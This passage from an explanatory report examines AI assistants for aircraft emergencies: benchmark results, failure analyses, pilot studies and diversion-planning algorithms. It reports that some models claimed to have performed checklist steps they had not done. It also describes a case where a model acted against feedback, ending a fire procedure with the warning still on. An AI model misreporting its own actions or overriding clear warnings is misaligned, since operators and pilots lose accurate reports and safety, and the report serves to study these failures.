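These averages combine very different success rates for different emergencies. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 97% of its runs when one of the Seminole's engines failed in flight, but in only 1 of 12 when an engine caught fire. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 8 of 12 runs with an engine fire. Nine of the 12 models failed every run with an electrical fire in the Cessna. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would handle a particular emergency.

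Across all models, 1,604 of the 2,628 runs failed. In 1,068 of the failures (66.6%), the model met all critical goals but missed at least one other goal. In 516 (32.2%), it missed a critical goal, and in the remaining 20 (1.2%), it met every goal but violated a safety constraint.

The scoring is strict: one switch in the wrong position fails the whole run. Some of the partly completed runs would have left a pilot with a flyable aircraft and a few steps to correct. But a missed or wrong step that seems minor can matter later in the flight, and a pilot who thinks the procedure is complete has no reason to check for one.

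### Six kinds of failure

To find out what went wrong, Yuan and colleagues reviewed 557 failed runs from four models that show their reasoning as text (Qwen3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B). They used six labels, and a run can have more than one.

| Label | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Missing critical steps | Never performed or mentioned a required step in any run of that kind of emergency |
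| Reasoned deviation from the handbook | Gave a reason for doing something that conflicts with the handbook |
| Acting against feedback | Read that a problem remained, then took an unsafe action or ended the task |
| Execution drift | Listed a step and then omitted it, or claimed to have done a step that it had not done |
| Inconsistent execution | Omitted a step that it performed in another run, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, without giving a reason |
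| Misreading the situation | Drew a wrong conclusion from an instrument, a warning or the instructions |

Inconsistent execution was the most common label, at 54.4% of the failed runs (about 303), followed by reasoned deviation from the handbook at 39.1% (about 218). The labels depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what led to an action.

### An electrical fire that kept burning

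One of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed runs, on an electrical fire in the Cessna, shows how an early mistake can lead to several more. In the correct solution, the model first cuts off the fire's electricity and air by turning off the standby battery and master switch, closing the cabin vents, and turning off the cabin heat and air. It then uses the fire extinguisher and turns off the avionics (the radios and other electronic flight equipment) and the remaining electrical loads. Once the fire warning has gone, it can open the vents to clear the smoke, check the circuit breakers and restore power.

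DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly all of the first part but never turned off the standby battery, and the simulated fire kept burning. Its reasoning was that the battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". A standby battery supplies electricity when the main system does not, so leaving it armed made little sense when the aim was to cut power to a fire.

The model checked the warnings five more times, and each time the fire warning was still on. It read that the standby battery was armed but took no action on it. It said the warning light might stay on until a reset. It then opened the vents, turned the master switch back on and restored power to both avionics circuits. Five of these settings violated safety constraints. The model ended the task with the warning still on.

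The crew of Qantas flight 32 also doubted correct warnings, but they checked other displays before deciding to follow them. DeepSeek V4 Pro could have made a simpler check by comparing the switch positions with the procedure. A sensing checklist makes this comparison automatically and would have shown the standby battery step as incomplete.

In another run, the same model made the opposite mistake with the same switch. While restoring power after the fire was out, it left the standby battery off because turning it off had been an earlier step in the fire procedure. The handbook requires the pilot to arm the battery again when restoring power.

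### Different steps on different runs

Many of the models in the benchmark were inconsistent when they repeated the same task. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task that Yuan and colleagues tested (30.6%), the model succeeded in at least one of its three runs and failed in at least one other. The simulation always responds in the same way to the same actions, so the models caused the variation. Such failures are harder for developers to predict and test for than a mistake that a model always makes.

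The researchers also checked whether the steps a model left out of a failed run appeared in either of its other two runs of the same task. For 10 of the 12 models, they did more than half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they did 88% of the time, although it had only 25 omissions. These models could produce the missing steps but did not do so reliably.

Knowledge tests can therefore be misleading. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation. The models answered 74.4% to 89.2% correctly, but their safety-gated success rates ranged from 12.3% to 58.9%. A larger Qwen3.5 model did about as well on the questions as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its success rate was less than half as high.

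Inconsistency is a particular problem for training. If a rule-based system gave pilots a good answer in the simulator, it would give them the same answer in flight, but a language model might not.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. It succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of tasks, but would have done so on only about 38% if it had been equally likely to succeed on every task and each run had been independent. Developers could restrict an assistant to emergencies that it handles reliably, but they would need many more than three runs per task to identify those emergencies.

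Another option is to ask the model several times and compare the answers. This might reveal a step that the model left out of one answer, but it would take time and would not catch a mistake that appeared in all of them.

### Plausible advice that conflicts with the handbook

Some mistakes recurred across models. Yuan and colleagues found five types of reasoning that led at least three of the four models to depart from the handbook:

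- During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four models opened the cabin vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was still on. The handbook requires pilots to make sure the fire is out first, because the vents let in outside air.
- After the fire was out, three models left equipment such as the cabin heat or standby battery off because that seemed safer. The handbook turns it back on if the pilot needs electrical power to reach a place to land.
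- When the Cessna had an electrical charging or voltage fault, all four models kept the first avionics circuit on for navigation and communication. The handbook requires the pilot to turn it off to reduce the electrical load.
- During an engine fire in the Seminole, three models closed the cowl flap, which controls the flow of cooling air around the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen. The handbook has the pilot open it.
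- When a Seminole propeller turned too fast, three models shut down the engine because reducing power had not solved the problem. The handbook keeps the engine running and has the pilot slow the aircraft. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave up on the engine at 2,710 revolutions per minute, just 10 above the limit.

Pilots may find these errors harder to catch than an absurd answer. Closing off the air to a fire is good general advice, so a pilot under stress might accept it without remembering that this aircraft's procedure is different. A persuasive explanation could increase this overreliance.

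More capable models may not solve this problem quickly. Yuan and colleagues reviewed the reasoning of four models and counted failed items, meaning missed goals or violated constraints. The weakest model had 526 failed items with no visible reason, while the strongest had 114. The number of failed items with a visible reason, where the model had reasoned its way to a wrong action, varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model.

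The shared mistakes came from four kinds of emergency, which accounted for 20 of the 73 tasks. Across all 12 models, each 10-percentage-point increase in overall success tended to come with an increase of only 3.8 points on those 20 tasks, compared with 12.3 points on the other 53.

Part of that difference may come from how the researchers chose the 20 tasks. They selected emergencies in which the four reviewed models, including two of the stronger models, had made shared mistakes. They did not use GPT-5.6 Sol to choose the tasks, so its results are more convincing. It succeeded in 40% of its runs on these tasks and 80% on a comparison group that weaker models had found about equally hard.

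### What changes with the handbook in front of the model

The models in AeroCopilotBench had no handbook text and could not search for a checklist. Yuan and colleagues instructed them to use the standard procedures from memory. The results therefore don't show how often a system such as LeRAAT, which adds passages from the manuals to its prompt, would succeed.

Including the handbook in the prompt would probably help most where an aircraft's procedure conflicts with general knowledge. A model whose prompt says to open the cowl flap should be less likely to recommend closing it. Omitted steps might be harder to prevent, since several models left out steps that they had performed in other runs, and a model can also skip steps listed in its prompt.

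Retrieval could also introduce errors. The heading above the Cessna's steps for restoring electrical power limits them to cases where the fire is out and the pilot needs power to reach somewhere to land. If the search returned the steps without the heading, a model could advise the pilot to restore power while the fire was still burning.

Running the same 73 tasks with the handbook supplied would show how much of the problem is poor recall. Researchers could first give the models the correct pages and then make them rely on a search. The difference in results would show how much harm retrieval errors cause.

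The handbooks for both aircraft are public, so the models may have seen them in training. A model working from memory could do worse with an airline's private manuals. The benchmark also includes no airliners, which have more complicated systems and many more messages. Models released since the test may do better, so 72.6% is not an upper limit on what language models can do.

No pilot took part in the benchmark either. Its simulated captain gives one instruction and never intervenes, and the model may not ask questions. A real captain might have asked why the Cessna's fire warning was still on, or might have trusted the model and stopped checking the light. Yuan and colleagues say their results do not show that any model is safe for actual flight.

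Most AeroCopilotBench tasks are also textbook emergencies with a written procedure, the kind that crews handled well in the incident reports Burian and colleagues reviewed. The benchmark gives little evidence about emergencies in which several failures interact and no checklist fits. One sensible division of work would be for a model to suggest which procedure applies and why, while a conventional checklist supplies and tracks the steps.

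Schlichting and colleagues expect language models to be most useful in general aviation, which includes most private flying in light aircraft, because its pilots usually have less training than airline pilots. But less training may also make these pilots less able to spot bad advice, and they often fly without a second pilot who could question it.

### Airbus and Mistral AI

Airbus has begun to explore wider uses of this technology through a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral AI, announced on 28 May 2026 (Airbus, 2026). Airbus will buy licences for all of Mistral's products, which it can run on its own computers or in trusted cloud services. The uses it lists include producing technical documents, helping engineers with design and certification, and military work such as investigating cyberattacks.

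Airbus plans to explore running AI models on board aircraft in flight. Its example is automatic object recognition, which it says could improve situational awareness and safety. The announcement does not mention emergency procedures, a date for any cockpit product, or pilot assistance by name. However, Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) includes pilot assistance among the agreement's targets.

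A model on board would avoid the delay of querying a ground server and would keep working if the connection failed, but it would have to run on computing hardware the aircraft could carry. Object recognition could supply information that the alerting system lacks, such as the fuel leak that the tail camera showed on Qantas flight 32.

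## What happened when pilots flew with language-model assistants

AeroCopilotBench tested models without pilots, and few studies have looked at what people do with a model's advice. The most informative is *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a private company, Dynamic Object Language Labs. They had 23 volunteer pilots fly with one of two AI assistants in a simulator that recreated the conditions of real accidents.

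### Two take-offs from Telluride

Each pilot flew alone in Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020, using desk-mounted controls to fly a Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft. The task was to leave Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, at maximum weight on a 39°C day. Heat thins the air, so the aircraft performed as it normally would at 14,065 feet. A 10-knot wind from the east favoured runway 09, which slopes uphill towards a box canyon, a valley with a closed end. Taking off the other way, on runway 27, was safer despite the tailwind.

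In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only sign was that it turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of 2,650 to 2,700. Pilots had one attempt and passed if they rejected the take-off.

In the second, the engine worked and pilots passed if they climbed to 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. The G36's 419-page handbook calls for flaps up in those conditions, although most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered. Even a correct take-off left little margin. A pilot who pulled back to climb faster would lose speed, climb less and eventually stall. Pilots had up to two attempts.

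Arnold and colleagues assigned the pilots to the assistants at random. One group had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, which could retrieve information from the aircraft's manuals, YouTube videos about flying, and documents on runways and airspace. These pilots could type or speak questions to it, but they didn't have to use it.

The other group had LISA, the researchers' own agent, which combines fixed rules with machine learning. It read flight data such as airspeed and engine speed, compared the situation with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and spoke without being asked. On one flight it warned against runway 09, reminded the pilot to set the propeller and flaps, and gave a climb speed.

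| Assistant | Avoided the accident in scenario 1 | Reached 14,500 feet in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus with retrieval | 0% | 36% |
| LISA | 80% | 100% |

Eleven pilots had Claude, which leaves 12 for LISA, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number, while 80% of 10 is eight. Arnold and colleagues report results only for pilots who agreed to fly, so perhaps two declined, though the paper doesn't give a number. The results therefore leave out any pilot who made the safe decision not to take off in those conditions.

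Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. Assuming 10 pilots flew with LISA, chance alone would produce a difference as large as either of these in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments. The cause of the gap is much harder to determine.

### How two pilots crashed after wrong advice

Nine of the 11 pilots with Claude didn't use it in the second scenario. Arnold and colleagues take this as a sign that the first scenario had left them frustrated and distrustful. The other two used it, and both received wrong advice about the flaps because Claude applied the rule for typical training aircraft to the G36. The wrong setting reduced the aircraft's performance, and both pilots lost control and crashed. The paper gives no speeds, times or transcripts for either crash.

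According to the paper's abstract, the assistant led directly to the two crashes, while according to its results section, the advice contributed to them. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Seven of the 11 pilots failed the scenario, so five of the nine who never consulted Claude crashed too. The two who asked might have crashed anyway, because many pilots wrongly assumed that some flap would help. But a pilot who asks about a setting may already doubt it, and Claude's answer removed any doubt when a correct answer could have prompted them to change the setting.

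Claude's document store included the aircraft's manuals. Either the search missed the right passage or the model didn't follow it, and the paper doesn't establish which. Yuan and colleagues found similar mistakes when models followed general knowledge that conflicted with a particular aircraft's handbook. Claude 3 Opus is now several generations old, and a newer model might give the correct flap setting.

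### What the comparison tested

The two assistants differed in many ways. LISA could read the engine speed, while Arnold and colleagues don't describe Claude receiving any live flight data. A pilot who hadn't noticed the weak engine also had no reason to ask about it. The first scenario therefore mainly tested whether software with access to a low reading would report it. A fixed rule could have triggered a warning to stop if the engine produced too few revolutions at full power.

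The experiment showed that a question-and-answer assistant was little use to pilots who didn't know they had a problem. It can't show that Claude was worse than no help, because no group flew without an assistant. Nor can it show that language models are worse than rule-based systems, because no group had a language model that received live data and gave alerts without being asked.

LISA may also have had an unfair advantage, because it may have had access to reports on the accidents used to test it. It draws partly on NTSB accident reports, and the scenarios recreate accidents that the NTSB investigated, including one at Telluride. Arnold and colleagues don't say whether they removed the reports on those accidents, or on similar ones, before the test.

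The system could still be useful, since pilots do repeat old accidents. But its success rates would then apply to accidents whose reports it already had, and testing it on unfamiliar ones would require withholding the relevant reports. Arnold and colleagues also acknowledge that both scenarios are trivial to solve for a pilot with the right information, which isn't true of an emergency like Qantas flight 32.

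Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), a promotional article about the project, reports that the team is turning LISA into a line of "First Officer" products. Robertson is president of the company involved. At one point the article attributes "several accidents" to the flap advice, although the paper reports two.

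After flying, the pilots rated their assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and LISA scored much higher than Claude. Some ratings had little to do with the software. In exit interviews, pilots who had given Claude a 3 or 4 said they had barely used it or hadn't wanted to offend the researchers. A new pilot who gave LISA a 1 had deliberately ignored its advice and then blamed it for not preventing the accidents.

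### Three pilots' opinions of LeRAAT

The evidence on LeRAAT, the Stanford assistant that answers from live data and aircraft manuals, is mostly opinion. Schlichting and colleagues invited three professional pilots to fly its two scenarios, the fuel imbalance in cruise and the hydraulic failure on approach. All three singled out its ability to compare nearby airports and suggest a diversion. One, an A320 pilot, liked that it explained where the aircraft could go and why, and found that other systems lacked this. This matches what pilots in the DLR interviews had asked for.

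The three pilots also wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing, which would leave their hands free to fly. They asked for more information on runway directions and for the official notices that LeRAAT lacks.

Schlichting and colleagues also noticed that pilots who followed LeRAAT's instructions resolved the situation faster than those who didn't, especially during the approach. This is weak evidence that the instructions saved time, because with only three pilots, one of the two groups can have had only one person. The researchers also report no times and didn't randomly assign who would follow the advice. A pilot who already agreed with the assistant would have acted quickly without it, while one who had doubts would have spent time checking.

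Speed is also a poor measure of decision quality, because a pilot who accepts wrong advice immediately will finish sooner than one who questions it. Schlichting and colleagues caution that the observation is not necessarily a measure of success. They were already running a larger, quantitative study of LeRAAT in general aviation.

### From the simulator to a Learjet

The same laboratory tested its later assistant, which ran on an iPad, in a real aircraft. Twenty-four students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Beach, the pilots flew two specially designed scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure how it affected the pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of failures that are hard to interpret.

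This design has an advantage over the Telluride study because pilots differ a lot in skill, and comparing each pilot's two flights removes much of that difference. But a pilot who meets the same failure twice will recognise it the second time, and if the failures differ, one may be easier. Researchers can deal with these problems by varying whether pilots fly first with or without the assistant, and which failure they face with it. Neither Beach nor FlightGlobal, which also covered the trial, reports how the team handled them.

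The team staged rare and cascading failures in a full-motion simulator at Stanford because they were too dangerous to attempt in the Learjet. The simulator can show what happens when several systems fail together, and the flights can show whether a pilot can read and question a tablet in a moving aircraft with real radio calls. Test pilots train to evaluate unfamiliar equipment, so they may question an assistant more than a private pilot would.

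In early 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results and planned to publish them in a paper. None seems to have appeared by October 2026. One member of the test team said the flights had helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Those observations could be the most valuable part of the data, since workload could improve on average even if a few pilots trusted the wrong answer.

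Two European projects have tested other AI assistants with pilots, though their published descriptions don't present either assistant as a language model. In May 2025, four test pilots made four flights in a light aircraft with a digital copilot from a project called DARWIN. They acted out drowsiness, a pilot's collapse and passengers' medical problems. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* calls the trials a success but gives no measurements. The system also did more than advise, since a pilot's collapse triggered an automatic emergency landing.

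In the other project, DLR ran a simulator study with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes the study's design. Each pilot flew three situations, from taxiing to preparing for arrival, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions about how to continue the flight. They were still evaluating the data when the article was written.

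### A risk model from MITRE

The largest claimed benefit comes from a calculation rather than from flights with an assistant. In *Quantifying the Safety Benefits of a Digital Copilot in General Aviation* (2021), Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, estimated that a digital copilot would reduce accidents by 40% and fatal accidents by 66% if every general aviation pilot used it. MITRE's Digital Copilot is a prototype tablet application that recognises speech, answers questions such as whether a control tower will be open, and gives spoken alerts. Burns and colleagues describe no language model in it.

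To make the estimate, Burns and colleagues divided a flight into eight phases and listed 38 errors a pilot could make, such as failing to avoid bad weather. In their model, an accident happens when particular errors coincide with particular conditions, such as another aircraft on the runway. Each error has a basic probability, which the model multiplies by factors for stress, complexity and available time. They set the basic probabilities using accident records. The finished model produced 767 accidents a year, close to the 734 in the records, but this comparison partly tests the model against the data used to build it.

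They then needed to estimate how the Digital Copilot would change those probabilities. They sent 26 pilots a briefing about it and a spreadsheet. The pilots rated the workload they would expect for each task on a scale from 0 to 20, first without the application and then, for the 19 tasks it could affect, with it. The model converts the difference between the two ratings, ΔW, into a multiplier, w, for the probability of an error:

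w = e^(−0.56 × ΔW)

The average difference was 2.2 points, which gives a multiplier of about 0.29. If pilots expect a task to be 2.2 points easier, the model's estimate of their chance of an error falls by 71%. Burns and colleagues obtained the 0.56 by fitting a curve to six values that depended on the judgements of four specialists. So the estimate depends on how pilots imagined using the software and on an assumed link between workload and error.

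The formula is exponential, so small changes in the ratings have a large effect. When Burns and colleagues used the lower-quartile rating for each task instead of the mean, the estimated reduction fell to 10% for all accidents and 25% for fatal ones. Burns and Bonaceto (2020) used a related model in *An empirically benchmarked human reliability analysis of general aviation* and estimated a 20% reduction in accidents.

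The model can be only loosely connected to what the software does. For example, in the model, the Digital Copilot cuts the chance of mismanaging the aircraft's systems in cruise, including the fuel, by 55%, but the software doesn't monitor fuel levels or warn that fuel may run out. Its only help with fuel is a reminder to switch tanks, if the pilot requests one.

The model also provides almost no information about the emergencies in which crews want help. It includes pilot errors and outside conditions, but not equipment failures, such as an engine stopping, or wrong advice from the software. It therefore cannot reproduce the two flap crashes at Telluride.

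Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots rated the workload they expected, and that wishful thinking could have made the benefits look too large, or lack of experience could have made them look too small. They have more confidence in the model's ranking of individual errors. It showed, for example, that the Digital Copilot would reduce workload most during taxiing, where mistakes cause few accidents. This is a good use for such a model, because developers can use it to decide which features to work on before they pay for trials.

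### How much small trials can show about rare emergencies

A trial can easily miss an uncommon harmful event. If 24 pilots each make one flight with an assistant and none receives dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 12%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 24 flights. A sample of 32, the number of professional pilots in the diversion experiment *Beyond Recommendations*, would lower that limit only to 9%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a case. The same calculation applies to LISA's perfect score in the second scenario. If 10 pilots flew it, the true failure rate for LISA's users could still be as high as about 25%.

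Further trials would need to include other kinds of emergencies, not just more flights of the same two scenarios. The best model in AeroCopilotBench handled engine failures in the Seminole well but engine fires badly, so a trial with only engine failures would have made it look ready for use.

The test conditions could have made pilots more or less likely to notice a problem than on a real flight. Arnold and colleagues told their volunteers beforehand that the scenarios came from real accidents, so the pilots had reason to look for trouble. All 11 who flew with Claude still missed the weak engine, and pilots on an ordinary day might be even less alert. But the simulator didn't move and gave little peripheral vision, and in a real G36 a pilot might have felt the poor acceleration. A one-day trial also can't show how pilots treat an assistant that has given them good answers for months.

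Small trials are much better at finding hazards than at showing that a system is safe. Two crashes were enough to show that a pilot may act on a model's wrong answer even when the aircraft's manuals are in the model's document store. Researchers could study this more efficiently by deliberately giving pilots wrong advice instead of waiting for a model to make a rare mistake. A few dozen pilots could give a rough estimate of how often people accept wrong advice.

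Tests without pilots could measure how often a model gives wrong advice, since a computer can put the same emergency to it thousands of times. If a model gave a certain kind of wrong advice in 1 of 100 emergencies and pilots accepted it half the time, they would act on it in 1 of 200. Researchers would need to estimate this separately for each kind of error, because pilots are more likely to accept a wrong but believable flap setting than an absurd instruction.

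## How diversion systems choose and rank airports

Diversion systems usually rule out unsuitable airports first and then rank those that remain, because software can identify unsuitable airports more reliably than it can pick the best one. A researcher can check an assistant's flap setting against the one correct value in a handbook. An airport recommendation is harder to assess, because two good crews may choose different airports and both land safely.

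### From every airport to a short list

The system starts by finding the airports that the aircraft can still reach. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, a paper by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues on a NASA planner for damaged aircraft, notes that there may be hundreds for an airliner at high altitude. Damage shortens the list by reducing the aircraft's range and limiting how it can maneuver. For example, an aircraft that can turn in only one direction may need a long loop to line up with a nearby runway.

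Next, the system calculates the fuel left on arrival, which is the fuel on board minus what the aircraft will burn on the way. The burn rate depends on the failure. For example, flaps stuck partly out add drag. The fuel left on arrival can be misleading, as in one scenario that Paul and colleagues gave to pilots, where a hydraulic leak leaves an A320 able to lower its landing gear but not raise it again. If the crew then has to abandon the landing, the aircraft will burn far more fuel flying to the next airport with the gear down, so the first choice of airport also limits the crew to alternatives nearby.

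The system then estimates how much runway the aircraft needs. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, use a rule of thumb, with speeds in knots:

runway needed in feet ≈ 40 × (approach speed − headwind)

An aircraft approaching at 140 knots into a 10-knot headwind needs 5,200 feet of runway to stop. If damage forces it to approach at 180 knots, it needs 6,800 feet, and water, snow or ice can double that. The stop margin is the runway left after the aircraft stops.

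The system can use these figures to exclude airports. The prototype that Paul and colleagues tested marks a runway red if its stop margin is negative, its crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limit, or the weather is below the minimum for the approach. The relevant weather is the forecast for the landing time, because an airport that meets the limits now may not meet them in 40 minutes.

When no airport meets all the limits, the DLR assistant that Niermann and colleagues describe shows the airports with the lowest risk, warns that they are outside the limits, and lets the crew decide which limit to exceed. That is more useful than the "no result" that the performance program gave the crew of Qantas flight 32.

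### Scoring the airports that remain

The simplest way to rank the remaining airports is a weighted sum. The system gives each airport a subscore on every criterion, multiplies each subscore by a weight that reflects its importance, and adds the results:

score = sum of (weight × subscore)

Paul and colleagues cite a 2006 planner that combined eight factors in this way, including runway dimensions, distance and wind.

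In an invented example, an airliner's flaps are stuck partly extended. The aircraft has about 5.7 tonnes of fuel and burns 0.8 tonnes every 60 nautical miles. Three airports have passed the safety checks. The table gives each value, followed by its subscore from 0 to 100.

| Airport | Distance (nautical miles) | Fuel on arrival (tonnes) | Stop margin (metres) | Crosswind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
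| A | 40 (80) | 5.2 (80) | 300 (30) | 10 (50) |
| B | 100 (50) | 4.4 (60) | 700 (70) | 10 (50) |
| C | 160 (20) | 3.6 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 8 (60) |

Each subscore uses a simple scale from 0 to 100. Distance scores 100 at zero miles and 0 at 200 miles or more. Fuel scores 0 at 2 tonnes, the least this crew will accept, and 100 at 6 tonnes. The stop margin score rises from 0 at zero metres to 100 at 1,000 metres, and the crosswind score falls from 100 in calm air to 0 at the aircraft's limit of 20 knots.

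With a weight of 25% on each criterion, Airport A scores 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 60. The next table shows all three scores and what happens when the designer changes the formula.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four criteria, 25% each | **60** | 57.5 | 55 |
| Stop margin 40%, the others 20% each | 54 | 60 | **64** |
| A fifth criterion, a second runway, all at 20% | 48 | **66** | 64 |
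| Distance removed, the other three at a third each | 53 | 60 | **67** |

Airport A loses first place once the weight on stop margin passes about 29%, and raising the weight to 40% reverses the whole ranking. Nobody could say from first principles whether 25% or 30% is the correct weight.

In the third row, the designer adds a factor the system had left out, which is whether the airport has a second runway in case the first closes. Airport A has only one runway and scores 0, while B and C have two and score 100. This puts B first. The omission is realistic. In the online study by Paul and colleagues, 13 of 14 pilots said the prototype's filter for suitable airline airports did not cover what their airlines needed. They suggested adding maintenance, medical care, ground handling and independent backup runways.

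Fuel on arrival falls as distance rises, so a formula that includes both criteria counts nearness twice. When distance is left out, as in the last row, C comes first. A designer can therefore favour the nearest airport without meaning to, even by giving every criterion the same weight.

The safety checks have to come before the scoring because an unsafe airport could otherwise rank first. Suppose the example included a fourth airport only 10 miles away, with 5.6 tonnes of fuel left on arrival and a 2-knot crosswind, but a runway 200 metres too short. It would score 69, the highest of the four, even with 0 for stop margin.

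### Distance from an ideal airport

DLR's tablet application from its NICo project uses a different formula for the same four criteria. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, in *DLR Project NICo*, name it as TOPSIS, a method that compares each airport with two imaginary ones. The ideal airport combines the best value on each criterion from anywhere in the list, and the worst airport combines the worst values. After putting the criteria on a common scale, the method calculates how far each real airport is from both:

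closeness = distance from worst ÷ (distance from ideal + distance from worst)

A result of 1 means the airport is ideal on every criterion. With equal weights, standard TOPSIS gives the three invented airports 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, ranking them in the same order as the weighted sum.

TOPSIS takes its ideal and worst airports from the current list, so adding an airport can change the order of the others. Suppose the list gains another airport at 260 miles, with 2.2 tonnes of fuel on arrival, a 200-metre stop margin and a 12-knot crosswind. It is worse than A, B and C on every criterion, but it stretches the distance scale, so A's advantage in distance counts for less. B now scores 0.68, C 0.64 and A 0.58, and A drops from first to third. The weighted sum does not have this problem, because its scales are fixed in advance. A designer could also give TOPSIS fixed best and worst values.

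### Weights for different emergencies

The NICo application starts with equal weights and lets pilots change them. Niermann and colleagues' assistant instead changes the weights according to the kind of emergency. It evaluates 16 categories of information and recommends three airports. In its medical mode, it gives more weight to flight time, weather, medical care at the airport and the journey from there to a hospital. In its technical mode, it favours short flight times and suitable approach procedures. It also evaluates how far the runways exceed the manufacturer's minimum for that fault and whether maintenance is available.

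Some of the weights also reflect what pilots are likely to accept. The assistant gives more weight to airports ahead of the aircraft, partly because the aircraft keeps flying towards them while the crew decides. Niermann and colleagues also found that crews accept an airport ahead more readily, especially within about 30 degrees of their heading, even though the best one may be behind them. Adding weight for that reason could make crews more likely to accept the advice but make the advice slightly worse. It would be safer to rank airports on their merits and, when the best one is behind the aircraft, tell the crew why they should turn back.

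### Planning the route as well

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner plans a route to each runway and ranks the runways by the risk of the whole flight there, including the landing. Scoring only the airports could miss hazards along the way, such as a line of thunderstorms between the aircraft and the nearest suitable runway.

The version that NASA tested in a simulator in 2010 places 1,000 points in the surrounding airspace and connects each to its 100 nearest neighbours, producing a network of 100,000 short legs. The planner then searches the network for the lowest-risk route, trying the most promising routes first. These routes tend to wander, so a second search shortens and smooths them. The planner produces a ranked list in under six seconds, so it can update the list as the aircraft moves or the weather changes.

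To estimate the risk of a leg, an earlier prototype multiplied the chances of keeping control over each nautical mile:

P(leg) = (P(stable) × 0.9^S × 0.99)^D

D is the leg's length in nautical miles, and P(stable) is the chance of keeping control for one mile, given the damage. S is the severity of the weather, from 0 for clear air to 5 for the worst storms, icing or turbulence. The 0.99 allows for the damage getting worse. The planner multiplies the chance of failure by the number of people on board to estimate the expected deaths. For the approach, it also counts people on the ground, and for the landing it accounts for runway length, crosswind and emergency services.

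These probabilities are guesses. For an aircraft that otherwise handles normally, the formula gives only a 37% chance of completing a 100-mile flight in clear air, which is surely too low. Meuleau and colleagues wanted a rough ranking and never intended to show pilots the numbers. But the guesses still determine the ranking, because they implicitly set how much each risk counts relative to the others. One mile of the worst weather adds as much risk as about 52 miles of clear air, so the planner will choose a very long detour to avoid a storm.

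In one example over northeastern Arizona, the planner ranked runways using factors that a list of airports with their distances and winds would not show, including storms along the route and the aircraft's range and handling. Its first choice was a runway at Flagstaff, reached by flying around a line of thunderstorms. The opposite runway there was closer and had better winds, but the route to it went through the storms. When the researchers reduced the aircraft's range, it could no longer fly around them, and runways at Winslow moved to the top. Winslow also came first when they made the aircraft harder to control, because the routes there needed fewer turns.

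Newer planners use the same kind of information. The planner in *Emergency Trajectory Design* (Delahaye, Guitart and Feron, 2024) sets limits on how steeply the aircraft can descend and how tightly it can turn, then generates paths that account for weather, terrain and the landing site.

The greatest weakness of NASA's planner is that it needs as input the speeds, bank angles and descent rates at which the damaged aircraft remains controllable. Engineers can calculate these limits in advance for a failed engine or a jammed control surface, but not for arbitrary damage. The limits can also change during the flight. Meuleau and colleagues give the example of a damaged left wing that is leaking fuel. At first the aircraft tends to roll left because that wing produces less lift. As the fuel drains, the wing gets lighter, and eventually the aircraft tends to roll right. The safer crosswind direction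 for landing therefore depends on how long the flight to the runway takes.

### Five crews with the Emergency Landing Planner

The 2010 experiment is valuable because the crews also flew with simpler aids. Five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots each spent two days in a full-motion simulator of a large twin-engine airliner. One to three minutes into each run, the researchers simulated damage to the left wing, the horizontal stabilizer or the vertical stabilizer. An automatic controller helped keep the aircraft stable while the crew chose an airport and, in most runs, flew to it.

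Crews had the full planner on some runs. On others, they had either a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length or a list ranked by risk that left out weather along the way and gave no route. Each crew flew 16 runs, about 80 in all, so the runs could not cover all 108 possible combinations of aid, damage, weather and flight plan.

In mild weather, the planner was not measurably better than the simpler aids, because a large airport with a long runway was usually the best choice and crews found it easily. In poor weather, crews had to check one airport after another, and they generally decided faster with the planner. In a few of the hardest cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the simple list and 4 to 5 minutes with the planner. More severe damage did not increase the benefit, perhaps because the automatic controller left pilots enough time to choose an airport without the planner's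 help.

The planned routes had no clear effect on how quickly or how well crews decided. Pilots could build a workable route themselves, and they preferred gentler turns and a longer straight approach than the planner gave them. But they liked having the routes and preferred the planner even in mild weather, where it had no measured advantage, so relying on their opinions alone would have suggested that it helped everywhere.

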